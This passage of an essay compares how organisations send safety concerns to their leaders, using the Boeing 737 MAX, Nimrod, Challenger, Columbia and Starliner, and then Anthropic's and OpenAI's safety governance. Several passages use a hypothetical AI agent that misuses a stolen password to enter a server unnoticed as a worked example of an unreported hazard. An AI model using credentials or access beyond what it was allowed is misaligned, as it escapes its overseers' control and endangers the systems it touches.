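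| March 2016 | Boeing lets MCAS operate at low speeds and move the tail much further. In the same month, its chief technical pilot asks the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The FAA's training specialists, who agree to the request without knowing about the change |
| November 2016 | The chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, learns in a simulator that MCAS now operates at low speeds | The FAA's training specialists |
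| August 2017 | Boeing discovers that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors does not work on most MAX aircraft | The FAA and the airlines, until after the Lion Air crash |

The safety analysis assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. One slow response in the 2012 test didn't prove that assumption wrong, but it was a good reason to test more pilots. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee's main criticisms included faulty assumptions about pilots' response times.

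Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, told a colleague after the simulator session that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". If that was true, Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS before he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, so even an honest report from him would have been inaccurate. His conduct after he learned of the change is a separate question. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, and accepted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. But a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022.

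The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in June 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. Boeing could therefore truthfully say that the FAA knew, even though the officials who needed the information for their decisions didn't have it.

Boeing also failed to run an important test. In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when MCAS moved the tail by mistake, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that might cause this. A faulty sensor also sets off other warnings, including a violent shaking of the control column. The pilots of the two aircraft that crashed had to deal with these warnings as well as the tail movement, which Boeing's test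 pilots did not.

Republicans on the House committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This objection applies more to the committee's judgements about Boeing's culture than to the dates and contents of the company's own messages. The inspector general and the NTSB reached their findings separately from the committee.

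### Did staff trust Boeing's new reporting lines?

Boeing changed its reporting lines within months of the second crash. In August 2019 its board created a permanent committee to oversee aerospace safety. The following month, the company announced that its engineers would report up to the chief engineer, instead of mainly to the leaders of the businesses whose aircraft they worked on. NASA had similarly separated safety from programme management after losing the space shuttle Columbia.

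Boeing also created a Product and Services Safety organisation, whose head reported to both the chief engineer and the board committee. It oversaw the authorised representatives and investigated complaints of undue pressure and safety concerns that staff raised anonymously. This structure would have given an engineer worried about MCAS a direct way to report the problem to the board.

Congress ordered an independent review of these arrangements in a 2020 law. The expert panel reported to the FAA in February 2024, after examining more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewing over 250 people. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Many employees could not explain the company's safety management system or its purpose. Some doubted that the reporting channels would work openly and protect them from retaliation.

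The panel did find that the reorganisation had made it harder for managers to interfere with the authorised representatives or punish them. But managers could still retaliate through pay, or by ranking a representative low when the company decided whom to furlough, so the new reporting lines didn't give representatives much protection.

These findings cover what staff understood and feared, so they do not show how many safety problems the new reporting lines caught or missed. The panel also did most of its work before 5 January 2024, when a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Everyone on board survived. In June 2025 the NTSB concluded that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place. It blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers enough training, guidance and oversight.

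That accident is better evidence of how far the 2019 reforms reached than of whether they worked for engineers. Workers had opened the panel for a repair without recording it, so the inspectors who would normally check the bolts had no prompt to do so. Giving engineers better access to the board would not have revealed that the bolts were missing.

Later testimony suggests that distrust continued. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that managers had ignored his concerns about gaps between sections of the 787 airliner and moved him to another programme. Boeing disputed his technical claims and said it prohibited retaliation. It also said that reports through Speak Up, its internal reporting system, had risen by 500% in the first two months of 2024 compared with a year earlier. The increase could mean that staff had come to trust the system, that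 the accident had frightened them, or that managers had asked for more reports. Data on how many reports led to a repair, and on what happened to the people who made them, would be more informative.

### Three faults behind one phrase

A developer withholds a known hazard when someone in the company knows about it and the company does not tell the people who need to know. It fails to look when it never runs the test, or never asks the people who use the system. In other cases the developer reports accurately, but the reader lacks the skill, time or authority to judge the report. All three occurred in both cases:

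| Fault | Nimrod | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a known hazard | BAE Systems did not disclose how many hazards it had left open | Boeing did not give the FAA the result of the 2012 simulator test |
| Never looking for it | Nobody asked crews how they used the hot air pipe | Boeing did not test pilots with the warnings that a faulty sensor sets off |
| Reporting to a reader who cannot judge | The ministry gave a complex safety case to a junior manager | FAA flight-test staff knew of the stronger MCAS but were not the officials who decided on training |

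The MAX example in the last row fits imperfectly, because the flight-test staff may well have understood what they heard, but their knowledge did not reach the certification engineers and the training officials. The effect on the person making the decision is still much the same.

A regulator that hears nothing about a hazard can't tell whether the developer is hiding it or has never found it. The developer's internal records would usually settle the matter, since they would contain test results or messages about the hazard only if someone had found it. Investigators of the MAX got such messages only after 346 people had died.

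These faults also make each other worse. BAE Systems could conceal the open hazards in 2004 only because the people who received its reports did not read them. A developer that expects no questions also has less reason to run a test that might produce awkward results, since nobody will notice if it is missing.

### Is self-reporting still worth having?

There is a good case for letting developers report on the safety of their own systems. A developer can act on a problem within hours, while an outside body may have to request the data, find a specialist and negotiate access. The developer's engineers understand how the parts of the system affect each other, and they can run far more tests. Suppose an AI agent misuses a password in 5% of runs. A developer that runs it 40 times has an 87% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If the developer allows an outsider only ten runs, the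 outsider has a 40% chance and will more often than not report that nothing is wrong.

Outsiders can also assess safety badly. Haddon-Cave criticised the routine hiring of consultants to write military safety cases, because some had never visited the type of aircraft they were assessing. He quoted a railway inspector who had told an earlier inquiry that using consultants in this way was "completely ineffective". After the MAX crashes, Congress kept delegated certification but tightened the rules, requiring the FAA to approve individual representatives and prohibiting managers from interfering with them. So the argument is more about what safeguards developers' reports need than about whether developers should report on their own systems.

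The remedies for withholding information are duties to disclose it, penalties for breaking those duties, and a protected way for employees to speak up when they know a report is incomplete. The 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can act without a pilot's command. Giving the regulator access to raw results also helps. If the FAA had received the 2012 simulator data automatically, nobody at Boeing would have had to decide whether to mention it.

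These measures don't help with hazards that nobody has found, and they can discourage developers from looking. If a company is penalized only for hiding what it knows, its safest legal course is to avoid learning too much. A developer that never tests its agent with a password in the folder has nothing to disclose. The remedy is to require developers to look for hazards, let outsiders choose some of the tests, and have people who use the system help list the hazards. Haddon-Cave recommended that frontline operators and maintainers have a major role in writing safety cases. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", because someone who sets out to show that a system is safe may stop looking once the argument seems complete.

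More disclosure could make matters worse for a reader who can't judge a report, since a longer safety case will not help a ministry that cannot manage a long one. Haddon-Cave asked for short, easily understood documents that concentrated on the main hazards instead of giving minor ones equal attention. The reader also needs enough expertise to challenge the author. The Military Aviation Authority warns that organisations readily see the need for people who can write a safety case but often overlook the skills needed to criticise one.

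Haddon-Cave also found that auditors of safety cases tended to examine the process rather than the substance. Anyone who checked a Nimrod for a fire suppression system around the hot air pipe would have found none.

The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including a new independent authority to regulate military aviation, and he welcomed this in a statement that December (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*). Changing how people wrote safety cases took longer. The authority's audits later found that the armed forces still understood them poorly, especially when buying new aircraft. Too often, a safety case was still a collection of evidence without a clear argument connecting it, and the team buying the equipment led the work. The authority's manual now places responsibility for the safety case on the operator, who bears the risks. Operators need the manufacturer's design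 data to do this, so the ministry still depends on what the manufacturer chooses to tell it.

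## Does a direct line to the top work better than the management line?

In theory, a direct line should bring senior leaders fuller and franker reports than the management line does. Much of the evidence comes from NASA, which lost one space shuttle after engineers' concerns failed to stop its launch, and another after engineers' concerns failed to prompt a closer look at damage. NASA then created a separate route for dissent, and in 2026 it published an unflattering account of how dissenters over a later spacecraft had fared.

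### Where did the Challenger engineers' objection stop?

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work.

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the launch site would be below freezing overnight. They thought the rubber O-rings would seal too slowly in the cold. In a conference call that evening, the company recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Marshall's managers challenged this, and one said he was appalled. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. During the break, a senior manager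 told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, established who knew about the argument:

| Person | What he knew | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Lund, Thiokol | The engineers objected to a cold launch | Presented their objection, then joined the managers who reversed it |
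| Lawrence Mulloy, booster manager at Marshall | The objection and the reversal | Phoned Arnold Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, without mentioning the O-rings |
| Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager | The objection and the reversal | Decided not to refer the matter to Aldrich |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had opposed the launch, and the matter was now settled | Told nobody in charge of the launch |
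| Arnold Aldrich, shuttle programme manager | Nothing about the objection | Let the countdown continue |
| Jesse Moore, head of space flight at NASA headquarters | Nothing about the objection | Let the launch go ahead |

The objection therefore stopped twice, first among Thiokol's managers and then at Marshall. Reinartz's deputy had advised him to alert Aldrich. Mulloy told the commission that the O-rings were a matter for his level of management and that the launch would break no rule requiring a waiver. No launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joint.

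Using the management line more diligently might not have helped much. By 11 p.m. Reinartz could have told Aldrich, truthfully, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold, studied it and recommended launching. Lucas heard roughly this at five the next morning and saw no reason to intervene. The official recommendation left out the fact that engineers who knew the joint well still thought the launch was unsafe. Aldrich would have learned this if one of them had called him, and there were still more than ten hours before the scheduled launch.

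The launch director told the commission that NASA would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. The commission is probably right, but the launch director's testimony is weak evidence, because after seven deaths nobody in his position would have said he would have gone ahead anyway.

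It is less certain that an engineer would have made the call. Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest against the launch, testified that managers had the right to decide after hearing him and that he saw no point in doing more. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, seems more likely to have called. He kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz after the teleconference, and they told him they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity.

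A direct line also would not have changed the standard of proof. Lund said that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night it was trying to prove they would fail. It could not, because the data were inconclusive. An engineer with a direct line to Aldrich would have faced the same problem unless Aldrich had asked for proof that the launch was safe.

### How did the requests for images of Columbia end?

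On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Nobody had seen such a large piece of debris strike a shuttle so late in its ascent, according to a case study by NASA (2011). Sixteen days later, Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

News of the strike travelled quickly. Bob Page, who led the group studying the launch film, told Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site. Spaceflight Now reports that Hale then telephoned Ron Dittemore, who ran the shuttle programme, and Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission. The management line had worked well up to this point.

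The engineers also wanted photographs of the wing, which the Defense Department could take with classified equipment. Page asked Hale to look into it. NASA had formal procedures for such requests but had rarely used them, and other staff made their own requests through different channels. On 22 January Hale contacted a Defense Department representative directly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the department had begun to look for suitable equipment when Ham had the effort stopped.

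Ham told reporters that she never learned of the requests. The New York Times (2003) reported that she had heard someone wanted images and spent much of 22 January trying to find out who. She asked in the room where Rodney Rocha, a senior structural engineer who wanted the images, was working. Her account may be sincere, because she was looking for someone with an official requirement, while the engineers wanted the images to find out whether they had a problem. The engineers were in much the same position as Thiokol's, since they needed evidence of damage to justify a request for images that could show it.

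Rocha had emailed to ask about having the crew inspect the wing, and nobody replied. After managers turned down the images, he wrote a strongly worded email calling this the wrong decision, but did not send it. He told investigators that he did not want to jump the chain of command. He later said he regretted not speaking up at a meeting that Ham led. Rocha was a senior engineer who thought lives might be at risk, and he still held the belief about not bypassing the boss that Detert and Edmondson described.

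Other staff did go around the shuttle programme. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* notes that the board counted eight missed opportunities during the flight. In two of them, a safety manager at headquarters raised the images with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and William Readdy, the head of human space flight. O'Connor took no action, and Readdy accepted the Defense Department's offer of help only on the condition that it did not interfere with the department's other work. Columbia is therefore evidence against relying on the management line, but not good evidence that a direct line would have been enough.

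The delay mattered because the board thought NASA might have been able to rescue the crew. It was preparing another shuttle, Atlantis, for a later mission and might have launched it in time if managers had discovered the hole in the wing early in the flight.

### What did NASA build after Columbia?

The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA extended the idea to the whole agency. A programme manager still answers for cost, schedule and results. Engineers, safety specialists and doctors with "technical authority" report through their own chains of command to the chief engineer, the head of safety or the chief medical officer, and the programme they check does not fund them. If a programme manager wants to waive a technical requirement or accept a safety risk, the relevant technical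 authority has to agree.

NASA also set up a formal process for dissent. A person who disagrees with a decision can accept it, state the disagreement but support the decision, or ask for a review at a higher level. If they ask for a review, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and jointly present them to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal again at each level, up to the administrator who runs NASA.

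Under this process, Rocha and the managers who refused the images would have had to explain in one document why they disagreed, and someone above them would have had to decide. Rocha would not have had to choose between obeying and sending his superiors an angry email. The joint document also protects the managers, because the dissenter cannot present a one-sided account of them.

But the dissenter has to start the process and go on record against a decision that colleagues may want. The process also takes time, and a disagreement that comes up ten hours before a launch would need a much faster version than one about next year's design.

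NASA safely completed all 22 shuttle missions it flew after Columbia, but that is weak evidence that the reforms worked. The agency had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68% ((111/113)²²). NASA also redesigned the foam and inspected the shuttles in orbit, and either change could have prevented another loss without the dissent process.

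### How did dissent fare on Starliner?

Starliner is a spacecraft that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA. It first flew with a crew in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward to dock. The crew and flight controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked safely. Engineers then argued for weeks about whether the two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, should return in Starliner. NASA brought it back without a crew that September, and the astronauts came home on another company's spacecraft in March 2025.

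NASA released an independent team's report on the Starliner flight on 19 February 2026. Its organisational findings drew on 66 interviews with people from line engineers to senior managers, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Some interviewees thought optimistic leaders at NASA and Boeing presented data as if they were lobbying. The team concluded that this discouraged dissent, and one person compared opposing these leaders to "pushing a rock uphill". Others recalled yelling in meetings. Some also felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe instead of Boeing having to show it was safe, as had happened with Challenger's boosters 38 years earlier.

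The report states that leaders in NASA's commercial crew programme and at Boeing were "perceived as overly risk-tolerant and dismissive of dissenting views", according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). Roulette reports that NASA officials' fear that Boeing might leave the programme also influenced important decisions. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026), Roberto recognised many of the problems that he, Amy Edmondson and Richard Bohmer had found in their research on Columbia.

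NASA had run its dissent process for well over a decade by then, yet the interviews show that disagreeing was still uncomfortable. The process may nonetheless have made disagreement more effective. NASA decided not to return the crew on Starliner, as the doubters wanted, and that decision is better evidence than the interviews of whether the objections had an effect. A different thruster then failed during the empty return, and the loss of one more would have killed a crew, according to the investigators.

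The doubters were less successful before launch. NASA had seen thruster failures on both earlier test flights, and accepted the risk of more failures without determining whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. A direct line is most useful at that stage, when leaders can still delay a flight. Once two astronauts were in orbit, NASA's leaders were certain to hear about the problem anyway.

The report also reflects badly on senior leaders. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that leadership had failed at several levels, including the administrator at the time. He found it hard to imagine why nobody at the top had stepped in to refocus the teams. Isaacman only took office in December 2025, after the investigators had finished, so he was criticising his predecessors and had little to lose by it. But his criticism is relevant to any direct line, because the administrator is the last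 person a dissenter can appeal to.

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body, had been more favorable a year earlier, commending the agency's handling of the flight, according to Tribou (2025) in *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. The panel had good access. The cover letter to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists direct observation of decision-making and discussions with managers, employees and contractors. The panel may have been praising the decision to bring Starliner back without its crew, which still looks right. Or people may describe a bitter meeting more freely to an investigator months later than to a visitor at the time.

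The panel's next report was more critical. NASA had not declared a mishap or a serious close call when the thrusters failed, which left NASA and Boeing staff unsure who had authority over which decisions and who was responsible for the risk (SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*). The panel wants the rules to require a prompt declaration after any event that affects crew or spacecraft safety. Such a rule could help a nervous engineer more than another invitation to speak up, because the event itself would start the process. By June 2026, NASA and Boeing were still working through the investigators' findings, and the next flight, without a crew, was possibly a year away (Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026)).

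### Letters to the director of naval reactors

The Columbia board compared NASA with several organisations that handle dangerous technology, including the programme that designs and oversees the nuclear reactors on US Navy ships. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the programme and ran it for more than three decades.

In a lecture in the early 1980s, Rickover said that he required frequent spoken and written reports from many people, including the captains of nuclear ships, the heads of the programme's schools and laboratories, and its representatives at factories and shipyards. They had to tell him directly, in plain English, about the problems they had found. He set no fixed form, because a form would have limited what they could raise, and he did not want anyone else to filter the reports.

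A captain who must send the director one of these letters anyway has to decide only what to put in it. To use a hotline, someone must first decide that a problem is bad enough, and everyone knows that the call is an accusation or an alarm. Regular letters also make a lack of reported problems informative, since a shipyard representative who reports none for six months either had none, which would be unusual, or did not look for them. The board also noted that the programme's leaders encouraged minority opinions, and that if nobody offered one, managers had to examine the question critically themselves.

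The letter lets a ship's captain bypass the fleet commanders who want the ship at sea. But the director is responsible for designing and supporting the reactors as well as keeping them safe, whereas the board wanted NASA to separate technical authority from the shuttle programme. In both models, a technically expert leader hears about problems from people closer to the equipment, but only the director also has a schedule to meet.

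The Navy says its ships have never had a reactor accident, but it is hard to say how much of that record is due to the letters, because the programme has other safeguards. Rickover personally interviewed the officers who would run his reactors, and his successors serve eight-year terms, so a director is usually still in the post when a shortcut taken today causes trouble. An organisation that copied only the letters, the easiest part of the programme to copy, would lack these safeguards.

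### Who has to act on the report?

US aviation safety rules set duties for the person at the top. Airlines and certain other companies, now including some aircraft manufacturers, must name an "accountable executive" who has final authority over the operations covered by the company's certificate and controls the money and staff for them. This person remains ultimately responsible for the operations' safety, whatever else they delegate. They must also regularly review that safety and order improvements where performance falls short.

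The executive who receives safety reports most needs control of money and staff, which the senior responsible owner of the Ajax programme lacked. An executive with that control cannot hear a warning and then claim to be unable to pay for the remedy. Giving it to one executive also prevents several from each assuming that another is dealing with the problem, as happened with British patrol vehicles in Iraq.

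The rules do not depend on a direct line alone. Designated managers must report regularly to the accountable executive, and employees must have a confidential way to report hazards. The executive might receive a frontline worker's concern only as part of a monthly total.

### Can a reporting line change a culture?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied many industrial disasters, argues in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that an organisation's structure shapes its safety culture. By culture he means what people habitually do, which leaders can influence more easily than what people believe. If a refinery's engineers answer to a site manager whose bonus depends on profit, they will tend to defer to that manager, whatever the company tells them about safety. Hopkins recommends that they answer instead to more senior engineers, in a chain that ends with an executive who reports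 to the chief executive.

One of his main examples is the oil company BP. It left much of the responsibility for safety to its business units before explosions killed 15 people at the Texas City refinery in 2005 and 11 on the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010. After the second explosion, BP created a central safety function that reported to its chief executive and could intervene in the business units.

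Boeing's experience seems to count against Hopkins, because many of its staff still distrusted the reporting channels years after the company changed its reporting lines. He could answer that managers kept some influence over pay, so the structure had only partly changed. That reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any failed reform will have left some of the old structure in place. A prediction made in advance would be more convincing, for example that safety staff whose pay delivery managers cannot influence will report more problems within two years.

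None of these cases is a controlled comparison. Inquiries study disasters, so they find management lines that failed and seldom examine the many times a manager passed on a warning and someone fixed the fault. The Columbia board chose the naval reactors programme because of its good record, and did not look for organisations that had similar letters and bad accidents. NASA changed its reporting lines, equipment and leaders at about the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. A better test would compare similar teams with and without a direct line over the same period.

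### How much doubt should be enough?

A direct line needs a rule about when to use it. The Ajax review called for staff to escalate even "seeds of doubt", but leaders have limited time. An invented example shows the drawbacks of different rules.

Suppose that staff raise 500 concerns a year and ten of them are grave, meaning that the chief executive would stop a launch over them. Nobody can tell at first which ten. If staff wait for proof before reporting to the chief executive, they send up four of the grave concerns and about 1% of the others. If they escalate on doubt, they send up nine of the grave ones and about 20% of the others. The table also applies both rules to 50,000 alerts from automated monitors, again with ten grave ones among them:

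| Source | Rule | Reports sent up | Grave problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 concerns from staff | Wait for proof | 9 | 6 |
| 500 concerns from staff | Escalate on doubt | 107 | 1 |
| 50,000 automated alerts | Wait for proof | About 500 | 6 |
| 50,000 automated alerts | Escalate on doubt | About 10,000 | 1 |

For the staff concerns, escalating when in doubt is clearly better. The chief executive reads about two reports a week, and only one in 12 is grave, but the company catches five more grave problems a year. To catch each of those five, the chief executive has to read about 20 extra reports. If a report takes ten minutes to read, that is a little over three hours, a very small burden compared with losing a spacecraft.

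The same rule would not work for the automated alerts. The chief executive would receive 27 a day, fewer than one in a thousand of them grave, and would soon stop reading them. Someone has to triage the alerts first.

Triage can lose reports too. Suppose a small team reads the 10,000 alerts and passes on 90% of the grave ones and 1% of the rest. The chief executive then gets about 108 reports a year, including about eight of the ten grave problems. But if the team recognises only 44% of the grave alerts, only four of those problems reach the chief executive. The company would then do no better than if it had waited for proof, despite the alerts and the triage team.

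Spot checks are a poor way to find out which of these teams a company has. If one serious alert is among the 9,900 or so that the team rejected, a random check of 200 has only about a 2% chance of finding it. The company would learn more by slipping in 50 realistic test alerts that the team should pass on and counting how many get through. The delivery managers should not run the triage, for the same reason they should not be the only route for a human report.

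### Overload, and other objections

Judging by the figures above, a direct line would not swamp senior leaders, as long as people are the ones using it. Meetings can also cause overload, as they did on Starliner. The mission management team published no agendas, so people attended every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return. Scientific American reports that staff told investigators the frequent meetings overwhelmed them, while people outside Boeing and the commercial crew programme felt left out. A two-page written dissent, with a named person who must reply by a set date, would take far less of everyone's time.

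A more serious complaint from managers is that they lose authority when staff go over their heads, and may be the last to hear about faults in their own teams. The Challenger disaster provides some support for this. In the summer of 1985, Marshall and NASA headquarters reviewed the O-ring problem together without going through the office of Aldrich, the programme manager between them in the management line. He took part in the decision to launch without having that information, and told the Rogers Commission that bypassing his office had been a critical breakdown.

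The remedy is to keep the management line and add the direct one. The person reporting a problem can copy their manager, unless the report is about that manager's conduct. NASA's joint document achieves much the same result. Managers would still lose the power to decide alone whether a concern goes further, but that power was part of the problem at Marshall, where the commission was troubled by a tendency to contain serious problems and resolve them internally.

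A safety office can also come to think like the programme it checks, particularly if it relies on the programme for money, information or promotions. In 1986 nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call about the O-rings. In 2003 safety officials heard about the requests for images and left the matter to the shuttle's managers. NASA's separate funding was meant to prevent this, but the advisory panel's report for 2025 still listed technical authority among the agency's main challenges, according to NASA.

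Separate funding helps, and a board can also ask how often the safety office has opposed a launch and what happened next. If the office has approved 40 launches in a row, all 40 systems may have been safe, or the office may have stopped objecting. Reading a few of its files, including concerns it decided not to pass on, would help the board tell which. Staff also need a way to reach the board or an outside body without going through the safety office, in case that office doesn't pass on their reports.

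The hardest objection to answer is that a leader may hear the warning and carry on. In 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recorded that Discovery was not ready to launch because foam might again break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, heard their reasons and decided to launch. The two officials did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew and landed safely.

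Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, had taken no action on the Columbia images three years earlier. The new structure may have changed how he acted, but the deaths of seven colleagues could easily have done so on their own. The safe landing does not prove that Griffin was right.

Still, Griffin's decision was different from the one Aldrich and Moore made in 1986. He knew who disagreed and why, he had considered how the crew would survive if the objectors were right, and he could not have claimed afterwards that nobody had told him. A direct line can keep a leader informed and accountable in this way, but an organisation that also wants to prevent a leader from taking a risk its own experts reject has to give someone else the power to delay the launch.

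## How do AI developers route safety problems to their leaders?

NASA's programme managers need an independent technical authority to agree before they accept a safety risk. Anthropic comes closest to this among AI developers, because its risk assessments need approval from both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risks. At OpenAI, the safety staff advise and the company's leaders decide.

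| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a finding about a model? | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Safety teams, then the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides what to do? | The chief executive and the RSO | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Who can overrule them? | The board | The board |
| When does the board hear? | After the two have approved a Risk Report, and separately about suspected breaches of the policy | When leaders brief its Safety and Security Committee on a major release |
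| What if a report concerns the person who would receive it? | At least one board member receives reports about the RSO | Staff can use an anonymous hotline |

The Anthropic column follows version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026. The OpenAI column relies on older sources, including company statements from 2024 and the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI has since reorganised its safety teams.

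### One officer with several jobs

Anthropic has promised to have a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) since the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. The RSO receives reports of possible violations of the policy. The RSO also approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out and decides how to interpret it.

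Combining these powers lets an RSO who learns that an alarm is missing withhold approval for the launch and push for the staff needed to build one. The senior responsible owner of Ajax, by contrast, could not add anyone to the programme. But combining the powers also means that an employee who thinks a launch broke the policy may be complaining to the person who approved it.

Jared Kaplan was the RSO in December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, campaigns for developers to publish their rules on internal reporting. Kaplan and the previous RSO, Sam McCandlish, are two of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Kaplan held about 242 million shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If he is still the RSO, he has a large financial interest in the launches he approves. But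 a co-founder is harder to dismiss than an ordinary safety manager and has less reason to fear for his career if he refuses the chief executive.

The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two. If both must approve, the RSO's refusal should be enough to stop a launch, which would make the post more powerful than any safety role at OpenAI. NASA's process would send such a dispute to the next level with both positions in writing. At Anthropic, the board might never hear of a dispute that the two settled before approving the report.

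The board does receive other staff's comments on the draft, along with the Risk Report and the decision. Anthropic asks those staff to look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. Sharing their comments with the board resembles Sheldon's recommendation to include dissent in briefings, and it could inform the board of the tester's two bad runs even if the final report left them out.

### What can Anthropic's staff report?

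Anthropic's anonymous channel covers possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can submit reports through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Board members can also use the channel, and apparently so can research partners and organisations that test the company's models. AIWI calls the published rules "partial" because Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies that it had not made public.

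Some breaches of the policy are minor, and many dangerous problems don't breach it. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists the shortcomings it found in its first year under the policy, including a set of evaluations it finished three days late. An employee could have reported that delay through the channel. The tester whose agent opened a server with a stolen password probably couldn't have reported that incident, since no employee had broken a rule.

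The tester might still have a case if the agent's behaviour contradicted a Risk Report. Anthropic commits to keep the protections it describes in these reports, or to track and report noteworthy changes. Suppose a Risk Report described an alarm on every server, but no alarm sounded when the agent got in. If the company knew the alarm was missing and didn't record the change, the tester would have a possible breach to report.

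The channel also depends on how many firm commitments the policy contains. GovAI explains that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with narrower commitments to delay in certain situations, for example when Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead over competitors. Anthropic describes its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. An employee may therefore be right that the company should stop, but have no breach of the policy to report.

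Anthropic updated its rules for reporting breaches internally in February and published them in March. The update added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might violate the policy. The tester could use this informal option to raise awareness of the missing alarm, asking whether it matters before accusing anyone of hiding it.

### Who reads a report about the RSO?

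Anthropic's staff can take safety problems to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. As of December 2025, reports about the RSO's behaviour went to Anthropic's president. The July 2026 policy requires at least one board member to receive them.

Daniela Amodei alone could satisfy both rules, because she is Anthropic's president and also chairs its board. She is the chief executive's sister and co-founded the company with Kaplan. A report about one founder could therefore go to another without breaking the policy. Anthropic could prevent this by naming an outside director as the recipient, such as Reed Hastings, its lead independent director.

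The Responsible Scaling Policy contains no equivalent commitment for reports about the chief executive, who shares responsibility for approving every Risk Report. A tester who believed the chief executive had ignored a finding could still write to the Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive, but the policy does not guarantee that a director would see the report.

Anonymity offers limited protection when few people know about a problem. If only four people saw the agent's two bad runs, a reader has a one in four chance of guessing who reported them, even without looking at the writing style. Figures that AIWI cites from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, help explain why staff might worry. In 2021, insiders had reported internally first in 75% of the regulator's successful cases. In the retaliation cases it documented, 95% of the people had reported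 internally first.

The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same group, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator ((95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25)), but the real ratio could be quite different. An employer also can't punish someone it doesn't know has reported, which would produce a gap even at companies that treat most internal reports well. In its policy, Anthropic promises to protect people who report, and not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts not to criticise the company) to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

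### What can Anthropic's board and Trust do?

Anthropic has a second body that oversees its leaders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic (2026), its members own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to persuade the directors to do it or replace them.

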